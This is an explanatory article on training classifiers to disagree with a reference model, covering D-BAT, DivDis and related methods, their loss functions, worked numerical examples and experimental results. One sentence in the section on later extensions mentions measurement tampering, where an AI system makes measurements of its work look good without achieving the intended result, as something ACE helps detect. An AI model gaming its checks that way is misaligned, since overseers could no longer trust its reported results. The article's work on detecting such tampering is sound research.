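# Training diverse predictors by maximising disagreement with a reference model

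## What does it mean to train a model to disagree with a reference?

Training a model to disagree with a reference is a way to find a second solution to a classification task. A developer first trains a reference model in the ordinary way. The developer then trains a main model on the same labelled examples, but adds a disagreement term to the loss that rewards the main model for predicting differently from the reference model on other inputs. The technique is meant for tasks where the labelled examples allow several solutions but ordinary training keeps finding the same one.

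*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) had used a looser version, with most cows on grass, as a thought experiment. In the strict version, two different classifiers reach perfect accuracy. One recognises the animal, while the other recognises the background and labels anything green a cow. Neither these photographs nor a held-out test set from the same source can distinguish the two classifiers, but a picture of a cow in the desert would.

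D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification, meaning that a training pipeline could return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. The background is a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. Real datasets contain such cues too. Lee and colleagues point to chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then do worse on untreated patients.

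Some spurious features are not cases of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink can reflect a doctor's judgement that the rest of the image lacks, so the most accurate predictor on that dataset has to use it. In the cows and camels example, by contrast, the animal classifier loses no accuracy on the training data. Disagreement training can only find a second solution if one exists that also fits the labels.

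### Why ordinary training keeps finding the same cue

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's weights. These changes shrink as the remaining error shrinks. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, gives the intuition that once a network can identify cows from the grass in the pictures, the gradients on those pictures are close to zero, and nothing pushes the network to learn what a cow looks like. This tendency to settle on the simplest sufficient cue is called simplicity bias.

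Neural networks' preference for simple features can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) paired handwritten digits with photographs of vehicles. Images in one class joined a 0 to a car, and images in the other joined a 1 to a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks learned the task perfectly. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers randomised the digits, but did not change when they randomised the vehicles. The vehicles were not too hard to learn, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy on them alone. The researchers also proved, for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset, that gradient descent puts almost all the useful weight on a feature that separates the classes with a single straight boundary. It hardly changes the weights on an equally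 predictive feature that needs a boundary made of more straight pieces.

Retraining a model from new random weights may not make it rely on a different cue. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, using training images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, scale and orientation predicted the label equally well. Across three architectures, each trained from ten random starts, colour was by far the preferred cue. Two of the architectures used essentially nothing else, and their accuracy on every other cue was one in three, the chance level for three classes. Scimeca and colleagues' explanation is that far more settings of the weights classify by colour than by the harder cues, so a random start will nearly always lead to a colour-based solution.

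D'Amour's group found that pipelines identical except for the random seed can produce predictors with distinct shortcuts, which seems to contradict this. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on how much the cues differ in difficulty. An experiment by Shah's group supports that reading. Combining independently trained networks helped when all the features were equally simple, but not when one simple, noisy feature competed with several complex ones. New seeds therefore give variety among cues of similar difficulty, but they are a poor way to move a model from an easy cue, such as the grass, to a harder one, such as the cow.

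More photographs of the same kind would not help much either. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a predictor and its total error over the training examples. More data increases only the total error, so a complex cue wins once there are enough examples for its better predictions to outweigh its complexity. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, the dataset sizes at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. On this account, though, networks never switch to the more complex cue if grass and cow predict the labels equally well. Even when the complex cue predicts better, switching may take many examples. Shah's networks, trained on 40,000, still relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored complex ones that were always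 right.

Blocking the solution a network finds first does work. Yunis trained a small network on the digit-and-vehicle images in successive rounds, each time barring the main weight directions used in earlier rounds. In early rounds, the network relied entirely on the digits. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles produced error rates above 60%, so the network had come to rely on them without any new labels. A disagreement term has the same purpose, but it acts on the model's predictions and leaves its weights unrestricted.

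### The general objective

Write $g$ for the reference model and $f$ for the main model. The training data $T$ contain $n$ labelled examples, and the disagreement data $U$ contain $m$ inputs that need no labels. The main model minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\;+\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in U}A\big(f(x),g(x)\big).$$

The first sum is the usual loss on the labels. In the second, $A$ measures agreement: it is large when the two models make similar predictions and small when they differ. The disagreement weight $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between the two. At zero, training is ordinary training; at a very high value, the main model can lower its total loss by giving up correct labels for the sake of being different. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, state the same objective for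 any number of models, averaging the agreement over all pairs. (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning data unlike the training data.)

Suppose the reference model has learned to classify by background, and the disagreement data include cows on sand. A second background classifier and an animal classifier fit the training photographs equally well, so the first sum is the same for both. The reference model predicts "camel" for a cow in the desert. A second background classifier would also predict "camel" and incur a penalty for agreeing, while the animal classifier predicts "cow" and incurs a much smaller one. The total is therefore lower for the animal classifier, although nobody has labelled the desert picture. However, any other function that fits the labels and contradicts the reference model on $U$ also gets a low total, even if it is useless for recognising animals.

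### Measuring the distance between two predictions

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score $z_k$ per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Scores of 2.2 for "camel" and 0 for "cow" become probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose these are the reference model's probabilities $p$ for the cow on sand, and the main model's probabilities $q$ are 0.2 for "camel" and 0.8 for "cow".

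The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ measures how spread out a single prediction is. It is zero for a prediction made with certainty and 0.693 for an even split between two classes. The reference model's prediction has an entropy of 0.325.

The cross-entropy between two predictions $p$ and $q$ is $H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$. It is large when $q$ gives little probability to classes that $p$ favours. In the example it is 1.471. The usual label loss is the special case where $p$ puts all its probability on the correct class, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that class. If someone labelled the picture "cow", the main model's loss on it would be 0.223 and the reference model's 2.303.

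The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is what remains of the cross-entropy after subtracting the entropy of $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} = H(p,q) - H(p).$$

That gives 1.471 − 0.325 = 1.146. Two identical predictions have a divergence of zero. The order of the predictions matters, and starting from the main model's prediction instead gives 1.363. A disagreement term built from quantities like these has to make them large, whereas ordinary training makes them small.

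### Three design choices

The objective doesn't specify how to measure agreement. The most direct measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two models predict different classes. This rate changes only when a prediction flips, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and practical methods use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. D-BAT, the method introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), rewards a high probability that the two models pick different classes. DivDis (Lee and colleagues) instead pushes the predictions towards statistical independence. Another option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the separate entropies. It is 0.275 for the cow on sand and at most 0.693 for any two models.

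The choice of disagreement data matters at least as much. If every unlabelled photograph also shows cows on grass or camels on sand, the background and animal classifiers agree on all of them, so the disagreement term cannot separate the two. Benoit and colleagues describe the data by a "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the spurious classifier gives the true label. For any reference model, the equivalent measure is its accuracy on the disagreement data, or reference accuracy, $r$. With the background classifier as the reference, $r$ is 1 for the matched photographs, where any disagreement with the reference is a mistake, 0 if all the cows are on sand and all the camels on grass, and 0.5 for an even mixture.

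Methods also differ in whether the reference model stays fixed. Pagliardini's group first tried training both models together, found the process unstable, and switched to training one after the other. DivDis trains its classifiers jointly, as separate output layers, or heads, on a shared network. If the reference model is frozen, the developer knows which solution the main model has to avoid. In joint training both solutions change, and either may end up relying on the simple cue. This choice is independent of how agreement is measured, as Benoit and colleagues showed by building a sequential version of DivDis.

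These options can be freely combined. For remote sensing, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads jointly and blurs each training image with probability 0.3. The heads learn the labels from the clean images and maximise their Jensen–Shannon divergence on the blurred ones, so the method needs no separate unlabelled data.

### What the disagreement is for

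The idea that models should differ is older than the concern with spurious features. It comes from research on ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are combined. According to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), Hansen and Salamon encouraged differences between networks in 1990 by giving each a different part of the training data. In 1994, Krogh and Vedelsby showed that when an ensemble averages numerical predictions, its squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. For example, if the truth is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The variance of their predictions is 9, so the ensemble's prediction of 11 has a squared error of 1. In 1999, Liu and Yao's negative correlation learning added a diversity term to the training loss, which *Ensemble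 Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) describes as an early explicit term of this kind.

Classification offers no such guarantee. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) notes that an ensemble of classifiers can do worse than its average member. With three classifiers and three pictures, a majority vote gets every picture right if each classifier errs on a different one, but gets every picture wrong if each classifier is right on a different one. The amount of disagreement is the same in both cases. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) gives a formula for voting in which disagreement with the majority lowers the error where the majority is right and raises it where the majority is wrong.

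A developer may want a better ensemble, a better single model, or a warning of uncertainty. For a better single model, only one of the candidates has to be good. Lee and colleagues choose among theirs using a few extra labels, ideally for the pictures the candidates disagree on most. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses disagreement as a warning. If differently biased heads make inconsistent predictions for an input, it treats that input as an outlier that belongs to none of the known classes. Disagreement can signal uncertainty in this way even when every head is wrong.

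The same pair of models can therefore succeed at one aim and fail at another. For the cow on sand, averaging the reference and main models' predictions gives 0.55 for "camel" and 0.45 for "cow". The ensemble is wrong, but its near-even split is a clear warning that the prediction is uncertain, and the main model alone gives the right answer.

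## How does agree-to-disagree training find a second solution?

*Agree to Disagree* introduced D-BAT, or Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. Pagliardini and colleagues released it as a preprint in February 2022 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. Lee's group developed DivDis at about the same time, and in 2021 Ţifrea, Stavarache and Yang had already used disagreement within an ensemble to detect unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini's group started from a different problem, namely how wrong a model might be on unlabelled data.

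### Bounding an error that nobody can measure

A developer with a reference model $g$ and a set $U$ of unlabelled photographs can measure the disagreement rate $\delta(g,h)$ between $g$ and any other model $h$ on $U$. The error of $g$ on $U$ is $\delta(g,h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the correct labelling, but the developer cannot measure this without labels.

Pagliardini and colleagues assume that the correct labelling also fits the training data. It then belongs to the set $F$ of all models that fit the training data as well as possible. The largest disagreement over the whole set cannot be smaller than the disagreement with one of its members, so

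$$\delta(g,h^*)\;\le\;\max_{h\in F}\,\delta(g,h).$$

A developer can estimate the right-hand side without labels for $U$ by searching $F$ for the model that disagrees with $g$ most often. This search produces D-BAT's main model $f$.

Suppose $U$ contains 100 photographs, 60 of which show the animal on the unusual background, and $F$ contains only the background classifier and the animal classifier. The two disagree on 60 photographs, so the bound is 60%, which matches the background classifier's actual error. A larger $F$ gives a looser bound. Benoit and colleagues point out that a neural network flexible enough to represent any labelling can fit the training data and still give any combination of answers on new inputs. One such network disagrees with $g$ on all 100 photographs, which raises the bound to 100% and makes it uninformative.

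Keeping both models gives only a little protection. If $f$ contradicts $g$ on every photograph in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right each time, so the better one is right on at least half of the photographs, which is only chance level. The worst-case argument is a reason to look for a very different model, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find the animal classifier.

The bound is related to "discrepancy", which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced in 2009 to study how well models transfer between datasets. Their measure is the largest disagreement among all models, including those that get the training labels wrong. Restricting the search to $F$ makes the bound tighter. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes D-BAT as a training method based on this kind of discrepancy, and shows that some losses used in such searches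 do not reliably maximise disagreement.

Pagliardini and colleagues make two changes so that gradient descent can do the search. They minimise an agreement loss $A$ instead of maximising disagreement. They also replace the strict requirement that $f$ belong to $F$ with a penalty for errors on the labels, which gives the general objective introduced earlier.

### The agreement loss

For two classes, 0 and 1, the loss on a single input is

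$$A(g,f)=-\log\big(p_g(0)\,p_f(1)+p_g(1)\,p_f(0)\big),$$

where $p_g$ and $p_f$ are the two models' predicted probabilities. The quantity in brackets is the probability of getting two different classes when drawing one class at random from each prediction.

For the cow on sand, the two predictions from the earlier example give a bracket of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and a loss of 0.301. A main model that copies the reference has a bracket of 0.18 and a loss of 1.715. The lowest possible loss for this picture is 0.105, which the main model reaches when it is certain of "cow".

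The reference model's confidence determines how much each picture affects training. If the reference is certain of "camel", the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of the main model's probability for "cow". This is the ordinary loss for a picture labelled "cow", so the main model trains on the opposite of the reference's answer. If the reference gives 0.5 to each class, the bracket equals 0.5 whatever the main model predicts, so the picture has no effect on training.

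With more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues pick one class and merge all the others into "not that class". They pick either the reference's top class or the main model's, which also worked well in their experiments and takes less computation when there are more than two models. Suppose they use the reference's top class, and the reference gives 0.7 to "camel", 0.2 to "cow" and 0.1 to "horse", while the main model gives 0.1 to "camel". The bracket is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and the loss is 0.416, whether the main model gives its remaining 0.9 to "cow" or to "horse". Contradicting the reference therefore leaves 64 possible answers in a 65-class task, instead of the single one left in a two-class task.

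### One model after the other

Because the worst-case argument applies equally to both models, Pagliardini's group first tried training them together. Joint training sometimes worked, but it was unstable and tended to produce more complicated solutions. In a two-dimensional toy task, the classes could be separated by a single vertical line or by a more complex boundary made of horizontal pieces. Sequential training found the vertical line first and a different boundary second. Joint training produced two different boundaries of intermediate complexity, neither of which was the vertical line. The researchers wanted to keep the simplest solution because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious.

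In the final method, the developer freezes the reference model, then repeatedly draws some labelled examples and some inputs from $U$, computes the two losses, and updates only the main model. To train a third model, the developer averages the agreement loss over the two earlier models.

For the toy task, the researchers created disagreement data by moving each training point slightly in the direction that most reduced agreement between the models. They report that this doesn't work for images, because deep networks are so sensitive that a tiny, meaningless change to the pixels usually makes two models disagree.

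### Why the disagreement data need new combinations

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with two binary features, D-BAT learns the feature that the reference model did not. Suppose the features are colour and shape, and the training data contain only red squares, labelled 1, and blue circles, labelled 0. The reference model has learned colour, so it predicts 1 for anything red. The disagreement data contain only the two missing combinations, red circles and blue squares, in equal numbers.

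| Input | Found in | Reference model (colour) | Best prediction for the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | Training data | 1 | 1, to fit the label |
| Blue circle | Training data | 0 | 0, to fit the label |
| Red circle | Disagreement data | 1 | 0, to contradict the reference |
| Blue square | Disagreement data | 0 | 1, to contradict the reference |

The reference model assigns probability 1 to each of its answers, so the agreement loss is the average of $-\log p_f(0)$ on red circles and $-\log p_f(1)$ on blue squares. It reaches zero only if the main model predicts 0 for every red circle and 1 for every blue square. Together with the training labels, these predictions exactly match those of a shape classifier, even though nothing in the training specifies that shape matters.

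Data that only repeats the training combinations would not help, as with the matched photographs of cows and camels. Only one of the new combinations is not enough either. With red circles alone, the main model could learn shape, or it could learn to predict 1 only for objects that are both red and square. These rules differ on blue squares, which the model would never see.

The proof assumes that the reference model is wrong on all of the disagreement data, which is rarely true in practice, and that there are only four possible inputs. For two-class tasks with many inputs, Benoit and colleagues prove that a large set of models can meet the diversity requirement and still be useless. With 1,024 unlabelled images, there can be 2,047 models that all fit the training data, where any two disagree on at least half the images and none does better than chance. Something other than disagreement has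 to favour the useful solutions, and in practice this is the network's tendency to learn some features rather than others.

### Results on six datasets

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three artificial datasets in which a simple cue predicts the training labels perfectly. In Colored-MNIST, each handwritten digit has its own colour in the training images, so every 1 is pink and every 5 is orange, but the colours are random in the test images. Each image in the other two datasets is a "domino" that joins a 0 or 1 to a second image, which shows a coat or dress in one dataset and a car or truck in the other. In the test dominoes, the digit is random and the second image determines the label.

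They also used three natural datasets. Camelyon17 contains tissue images for detecting cancer, and its training and test images come from different hospitals. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds that match the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Office-Home contains images of 65 kinds of everyday object, with product pictures and clip art for training and photographs for testing.

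The table gives the test accuracy of the best single model in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with D-BAT.

| Dataset | Disagreement data from the test distribution | Disagreement data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3 → 90.2 | 27.1 → 90.1 |
| Digit and clothing dominoes | 52.9 → 94.8 | 52.9 → 89.0 |
| Digit and vehicle dominoes | 50.0 → 73.3 | 50.0 → 58.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 → 93.1 | 80.3 → 88.8 |
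| Waterbirds | 86.0 → 88.7 | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4 → 51.1 | 51.7 → 51.7 |

The artificial datasets give the clearest evidence that the main model learned a new feature. A model that uses only colour cannot reach 90.2% accuracy when the colours are random. The result for vehicles is less complete, since a network in the study by Shah's group learned to classify the vehicles alone far more accurately, although it had a different architecture. About half of the disagreement images in the dominoes repeat a training combination because the pairing is random, so D-BAT worked there under conditions the theorem does not cover.

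The right-hand column shows results from a harder and more realistic test, because developers often have no images from the place where they will use a model. For Colored-MNIST, the researchers trained and tested on the digits 0 to 4 and used randomly coloured digits from 5 to 9 as disagreement data. For the dominoes, they paired the digits with other kinds of clothing, or with images of things such as frogs and cats. For Camelyon17, they used unlabelled images from another hospital. The result on Colored-MNIST was almost as good as in the easier setting, but the gain on the vehicle dominoes fell from 23.3 points to 8.

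Camelyon17 had the largest gain among the natural datasets, but that gain is harder to interpret. The researchers did not control which cues the images contained, so the higher accuracy does not show which new feature the main model learned. The best disagreement weight was also only 0.000001, the smallest value they tried. Such a small weight may still matter because the label loss has almost no gradient left once the model fits the labels. On Office-Home, the difference between single models was within the variation between runs. Averaging two D-BAT models gave 52.7% accuracy, against 52.0% for two ordinary ones.

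The researchers chose between D-BAT's two models by their accuracy on a labelled validation set, which in every experiment came from outside the training distribution. In Colored-MNIST, for example, the validation digits had random colours, and in Office-Home the validation images were photographs like those in the test set. On the natural datasets, the researchers also used these labels to set the disagreement weight. The accuracies therefore apply to a developer who has some labels from the new setting. A few labels would often be enough. Ten labelled digits with random colours, for instance, would almost always distinguish a model with 12% accuracy from one with 90%.

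Some earlier methods need no extra images, but they fail when the simple cue is always right. *Just Train Twice* (Liu et al., 2021) trains a reference model and then gives more weight to the examples it gets wrong. A colour classifier gets all the coloured training digits right, so it leaves no errors to give more weight to. D-BAT avoids this problem by using inputs on which the cue might fail, without needing to know which ones it fails on.

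### Recognising the dataset instead of the object

Pagliardini and colleagues concede that badly chosen disagreement data can create a new shortcut. The main model can learn to tell the training data from the disagreement data, then copy the reference model's answers on the training data and reverse them on the disagreement data. It then fits every label and disagrees with the reference wherever D-BAT requires, without learning a new feature for the task. The researchers expect this to happen whenever telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning another feature.

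In the vehicle dominoes, for example, every training image contains a car or a truck, while the disagreement images come from elsewhere and contain neither. A main model could therefore classify by the digit when it detects either vehicle and give the opposite answer when it doesn't, without learning to distinguish cars from trucks. Since every test image contains a car or a truck, the model would classify all of them by the random digit and get half right. The measured accuracy of 58.0% is not far above that, although the main model may instead have learned real features that transfer poorly from frogs to trucks.

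The shortcut is harmless in the theorem's four-input world, where a model can recognise disagreement data only by their new combinations of colour and shape. A model that follows colour for familiar combinations and predicts the opposite for new ones gives the same answers as a shape classifier. Real images contain many other clues to their origin, such as the camera, the hospital's staining process or the kind of object in the picture. Disagreement data that combine the training data's features in new ways contain fewer such clues.

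A large network can also memorise individual disagreement images. Pagliardini's group gives this as one reason why its larger networks needed smaller disagreement weights. The other reason is that the two datasets were similar. If the reference model is already right on the disagreement data, a large weight forces the main model to make mistakes. Across all the experiments, the best weight ranged from 1 down to 0.000001.

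A developer cannot detect the dataset shortcut from the training losses, because both losses are low whether the main model has learned a new feature or only which dataset each image came from. To detect it, the developer needs labelled examples that resemble the training data but in which the simple cue does not predict the label, like the randomly coloured digits.

### Later tests and extensions

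Benoit's group reran D-BAT with its published code and found that the results depended heavily on the choice of network. They tried several architectures and pretraining methods on Office-Home and on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird during training. Switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no network was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, predicted poorly which networks would work. These figures assume an oracle that always picks the better of the trained models, so selection errors do not explain the differences.

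The same disagreement data can work for one network and leave another near chance, partly because the choice of network affects which rule the reference model learns. Benoit and colleagues divided ten kinds of image into two classes and kept only training images on which two spurious rules also gave the right label. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one rule, and a ResNet-18, a common image network, tended to learn the other. They then varied the disagreement data. When the simple network's rule was always wrong on these data and the ResNet's rule was right half the time, the simple network reached 89.2% accuracy and the ResNet 56.7%. With the roles of the rules reversed, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet rose to 77.0%.

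Failed D-BAT runs still found a second regular pattern that networks could easily learn, but it was mostly the wrong one. One D-BAT model was right on only 60.1% of the test images. Yet two fresh networks trained on its answers agreed with each other on 82% of unseen images, almost as often as networks trained on the true classes (83%) and far more often than networks trained on random answers (63%).

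Training more models did not fix this. On the modified Waterbirds, with the second-best network, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background stayed at 57.1% whether there were two, three, four or five models. Pagliardini's group had found that larger D-BAT ensembles outperformed ordinary ensembles of the same size on Waterbirds and Office-Home. However, that group averaged the predictions of all the models, which can help even if no individual model improves, while Benoit's group scored only the best model.

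In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid collecting disagreement data by generating the images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into pictures. They trained it only on images with perfectly matched features, but it still produced new combinations of features if they stopped training at the right point. The pictures were unrealistic after too little training, and after too much the model mostly reproduced the old combinations.

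The generated images had a modest effect. Scimeca and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 networks with five different disagreement losses, none of them D-BAT's. On simple coloured shapes, all the ordinary networks relied on colour. With generated images, at most 11% switched to another feature, and in those ensembles the average accuracy on images like the training data fell from 100% to about 78%. Even with real images showing new combinations, at least 84% of the networks still used colour, so the quality of the generated images was not the main obstacle. On photographs of faces, ordinary networks relied on ethnicity, and up to 23% switched with generated images and up to 38% with real ones.

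*ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) introduces ACE, which encourages models to disagree confidently, but only on selected inputs, so that they do not have to contradict each other on images where the simple cue and the true feature predict the same label. ACE found meaningful alternative solutions on image and language tasks in which the cue predicted the training labels perfectly. It also performed well at detecting measurement tampering, where an AI system makes the measurements of its work look good without achieving the intended result.

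### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Pagliardini and colleagues also used D-BAT to detect inputs that a model should not be confident about. When the ensemble's models contradict each other, as with the cow on sand, their predictions average to a near-even split. Ordinary ensembles often fail to detect these inputs because all their members rely on the same feature.

In one experiment, they trained pairs of models to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, with the digits 2 to 9 as disagreement data. They then created images by blending a 0 with a 1 in varying proportions, and by continuing the same change beyond either digit. A good ensemble should be certain near the real digits and uncertain everywhere else. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes, while D-BAT pairs were also uncertain far from it. All the pairs had about 99% accuracy on real digits.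 The D-BAT pairs' uncertainty varied considerably over the 20 runs, because the training didn't specify how the models should behave on these images.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ensembles of four models learned five of the classes, and D-BAT used the other five as disagreement data. The researchers then showed the ensembles photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes. Ordinary ensembles often assigned a probability above 0.9 to a single class, as did a method that randomly switches off parts of one network. D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. On the five classes they had learned, D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

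This comparison does not isolate the effect of disagreement, because D-BAT also had the extra photographs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* provides a better control, using satellite images. It compares heads trained with and without the disagreement term on blurred images, with the rest of the design unchanged. The researchers chose blur because it made independently trained networks disagree while preserving the rough layout of a scene.

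The researchers measured how often an unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. On one collection of unfamiliar images, the disagreement term raised this figure from 95.1% to 97.1% for one type of network and from 91.3% to 92.1% for another. Accuracy on familiar images changed by at most 0.1 points. Blurred images are easy to recognise as blurred, so the heads could have learned to differ only on those. The gains on unblurred images from other collections indicate that some of the disagreement carried over.

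## What happens when cross-entropy or KL divergence is maximised?

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, so the simplest disagreement term is cross-entropy with its sign reversed, which pushes the main model's predictions away from the reference model's. KL divergence can be used in the same way. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* notes that earlier methods consistently use cross-entropy to fit the labels, but that there is no consensus on which loss to use for disagreement.

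Maximising cross-entropy or KL divergence may leave training without a value to settle at, because these losses have a lowest value but may have no highest one. They may also rise in more than one direction, and their behaviour depends on which of the two predictions comes first in the formula.

### When the reference model's prediction comes first

Take a two-class task and one picture from the disagreement data. Let $q$ be the frozen reference model's probability for "camel" and $p$ the main model's, which reverses the letters used earlier for the cow on sand. The main model computes $p$ from a single raw score $z$, called a logit, through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.94 gives 0.95 and a logit of 4.60 gives 0.99. The cross-entropy is

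$$H(q,p) = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is this quantity minus $H(q)$, the entropy of the reference model's prediction. Since the reference model is frozen, training cannot change $H(q)$, and the two measures have the same gradient:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}H(q,p)=\frac{\partial}{\partial z}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=p-q.$$

When the frozen reference model is the first argument, maximising cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising KL divergence. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) notes the same equivalence for minimising the two losses in ordinary training, where the labels are fixed.

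Ordinary training moves the logit against the gradient, which brings $p$ closer to $q$. Maximising moves the logit along the gradient, so $p$ falls if it is below $q$ and rises if it is above. Suppose the reference model gives "camel" a probability of $q=0.95$. If the main model gives "camel" 0.5, the gradient is −0.45 and the main model moves towards "cow", as the developer intended. If the main model gives "camel" 0.99, the gradient is +0.04 and the disagreement term moves it towards complete certainty of "camel", which both models already predicted. An exact copy of the reference model doesn't move, because the gradient is zero at $p=q$.

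This problem is worse when the reference model's confidence is low. If $q$ is 0.6, the term pushes a main model that predicts 0.7 towards 1, so both models still favour the same class. If $q$ is 0.5, the reference model favours neither class, yet the term still pushes the main model towards certainty in whichever class it already gives slightly more probability.

### A reward without an upper limit

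For $q=0.95$, the cross-entropy is lowest at $p=0.95$, where it equals 0.199. It rises to 2.85 if the main model gives "camel" a probability of 0.05, and to 4.38 at 0.01. It grows without limit as $p$ approaches either 0 or 1, but more slowly towards 1, where each unit change in the logit adds about 0.05, compared with about 0.95 towards 0. At a logit of 57, the main model gives "camel" a probability of almost exactly 1, and the cross-entropy is 2.85, the same as when it gives "camel" a probability of only 0.05.

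The total loss can therefore fall without limit even if the two models never disagree. Suppose the main model starts as a copy of a reference model that fits every label, and training multiplies all its logits by an ever larger number. Its predictions stay the same, but the label loss falls towards zero because its probabilities for the correct labels approach 1, and the cross-entropy on the disagreement data keeps growing. If $q$ is 0.95 on every disagreement picture, multiplying the logits by 100 raises the average cross-entropy to about 14.7, while the disagreement rate stays at zero.

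A smaller disagreement weight slows this process but doesn't give the loss a minimum, because a small fraction of an unlimited reward is still unlimited. The gradient on a single logit never exceeds 1 in size, so training won't necessarily become unstable right away. But the loss can keep falling until something else stops it, such as a penalty on large network weights or a fixed number of training steps.

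With more classes, the main model can increase the cross-entropy in more ways. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each class's score is the main model's probability for that class minus the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives 0.7 to "camel", 0.2 to "cow" and 0.1 to "horse". A main model that contradicts it with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 1.89. Another main model gives about 0.78 to "camel", 0.22 to "cow" and $e^{-50}$ to "horse". Its cross-entropy is 5.48, although it still predicts "camel". The "horse" term contributes 5 of that 5.48, even though neither model predicts "horse".

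### Using only the reference model's answer

A developer can remove the push towards agreement by replacing the reference model's probabilities with its predicted class, which sets $q$ to 1. The cross-entropy becomes $-\ln p$ and its gradient $p-1$, so maximising it always moves the main model away from "camel". Ruling out "horse" no longer directly increases the cross-entropy, which now depends only on the probability of "camel".

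The reward still has no upper limit, and its gradient is largest where the models already disagree. If the reference's answer is "camel" and the main model gives it probability $p$, the gradient with respect to the "camel" logit has size $1-p$. This is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. Training therefore does little on pictures where the models firmly agree and keeps pushing on pictures where they already disagree. As a result, a main model can earn a higher reward by disagreeing extremely on one picture than by disagreeing on all of them. On 100 disagreement pictures, a main model that always gives the reference's answer a probability of 0.01 has an average cross-entropy of 4.6, while one that agrees on 99 pictures but gives the reference's answer a logit of −1,000 on the last has an average of about 10.

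Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka proposed this loss in 2020. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out that in simple settings a classifier can make the loss arbitrarily low while agreeing with the reference on most inputs. They also compared it with D-BAT's loss and one of their own, using the same random seeds and settings for all three. The classifiers had to agree with a reference model on the training distribution and disagree with it on a different one. Maximised cross-entropy produced substantially less of this selective disagreement than either of the other two.

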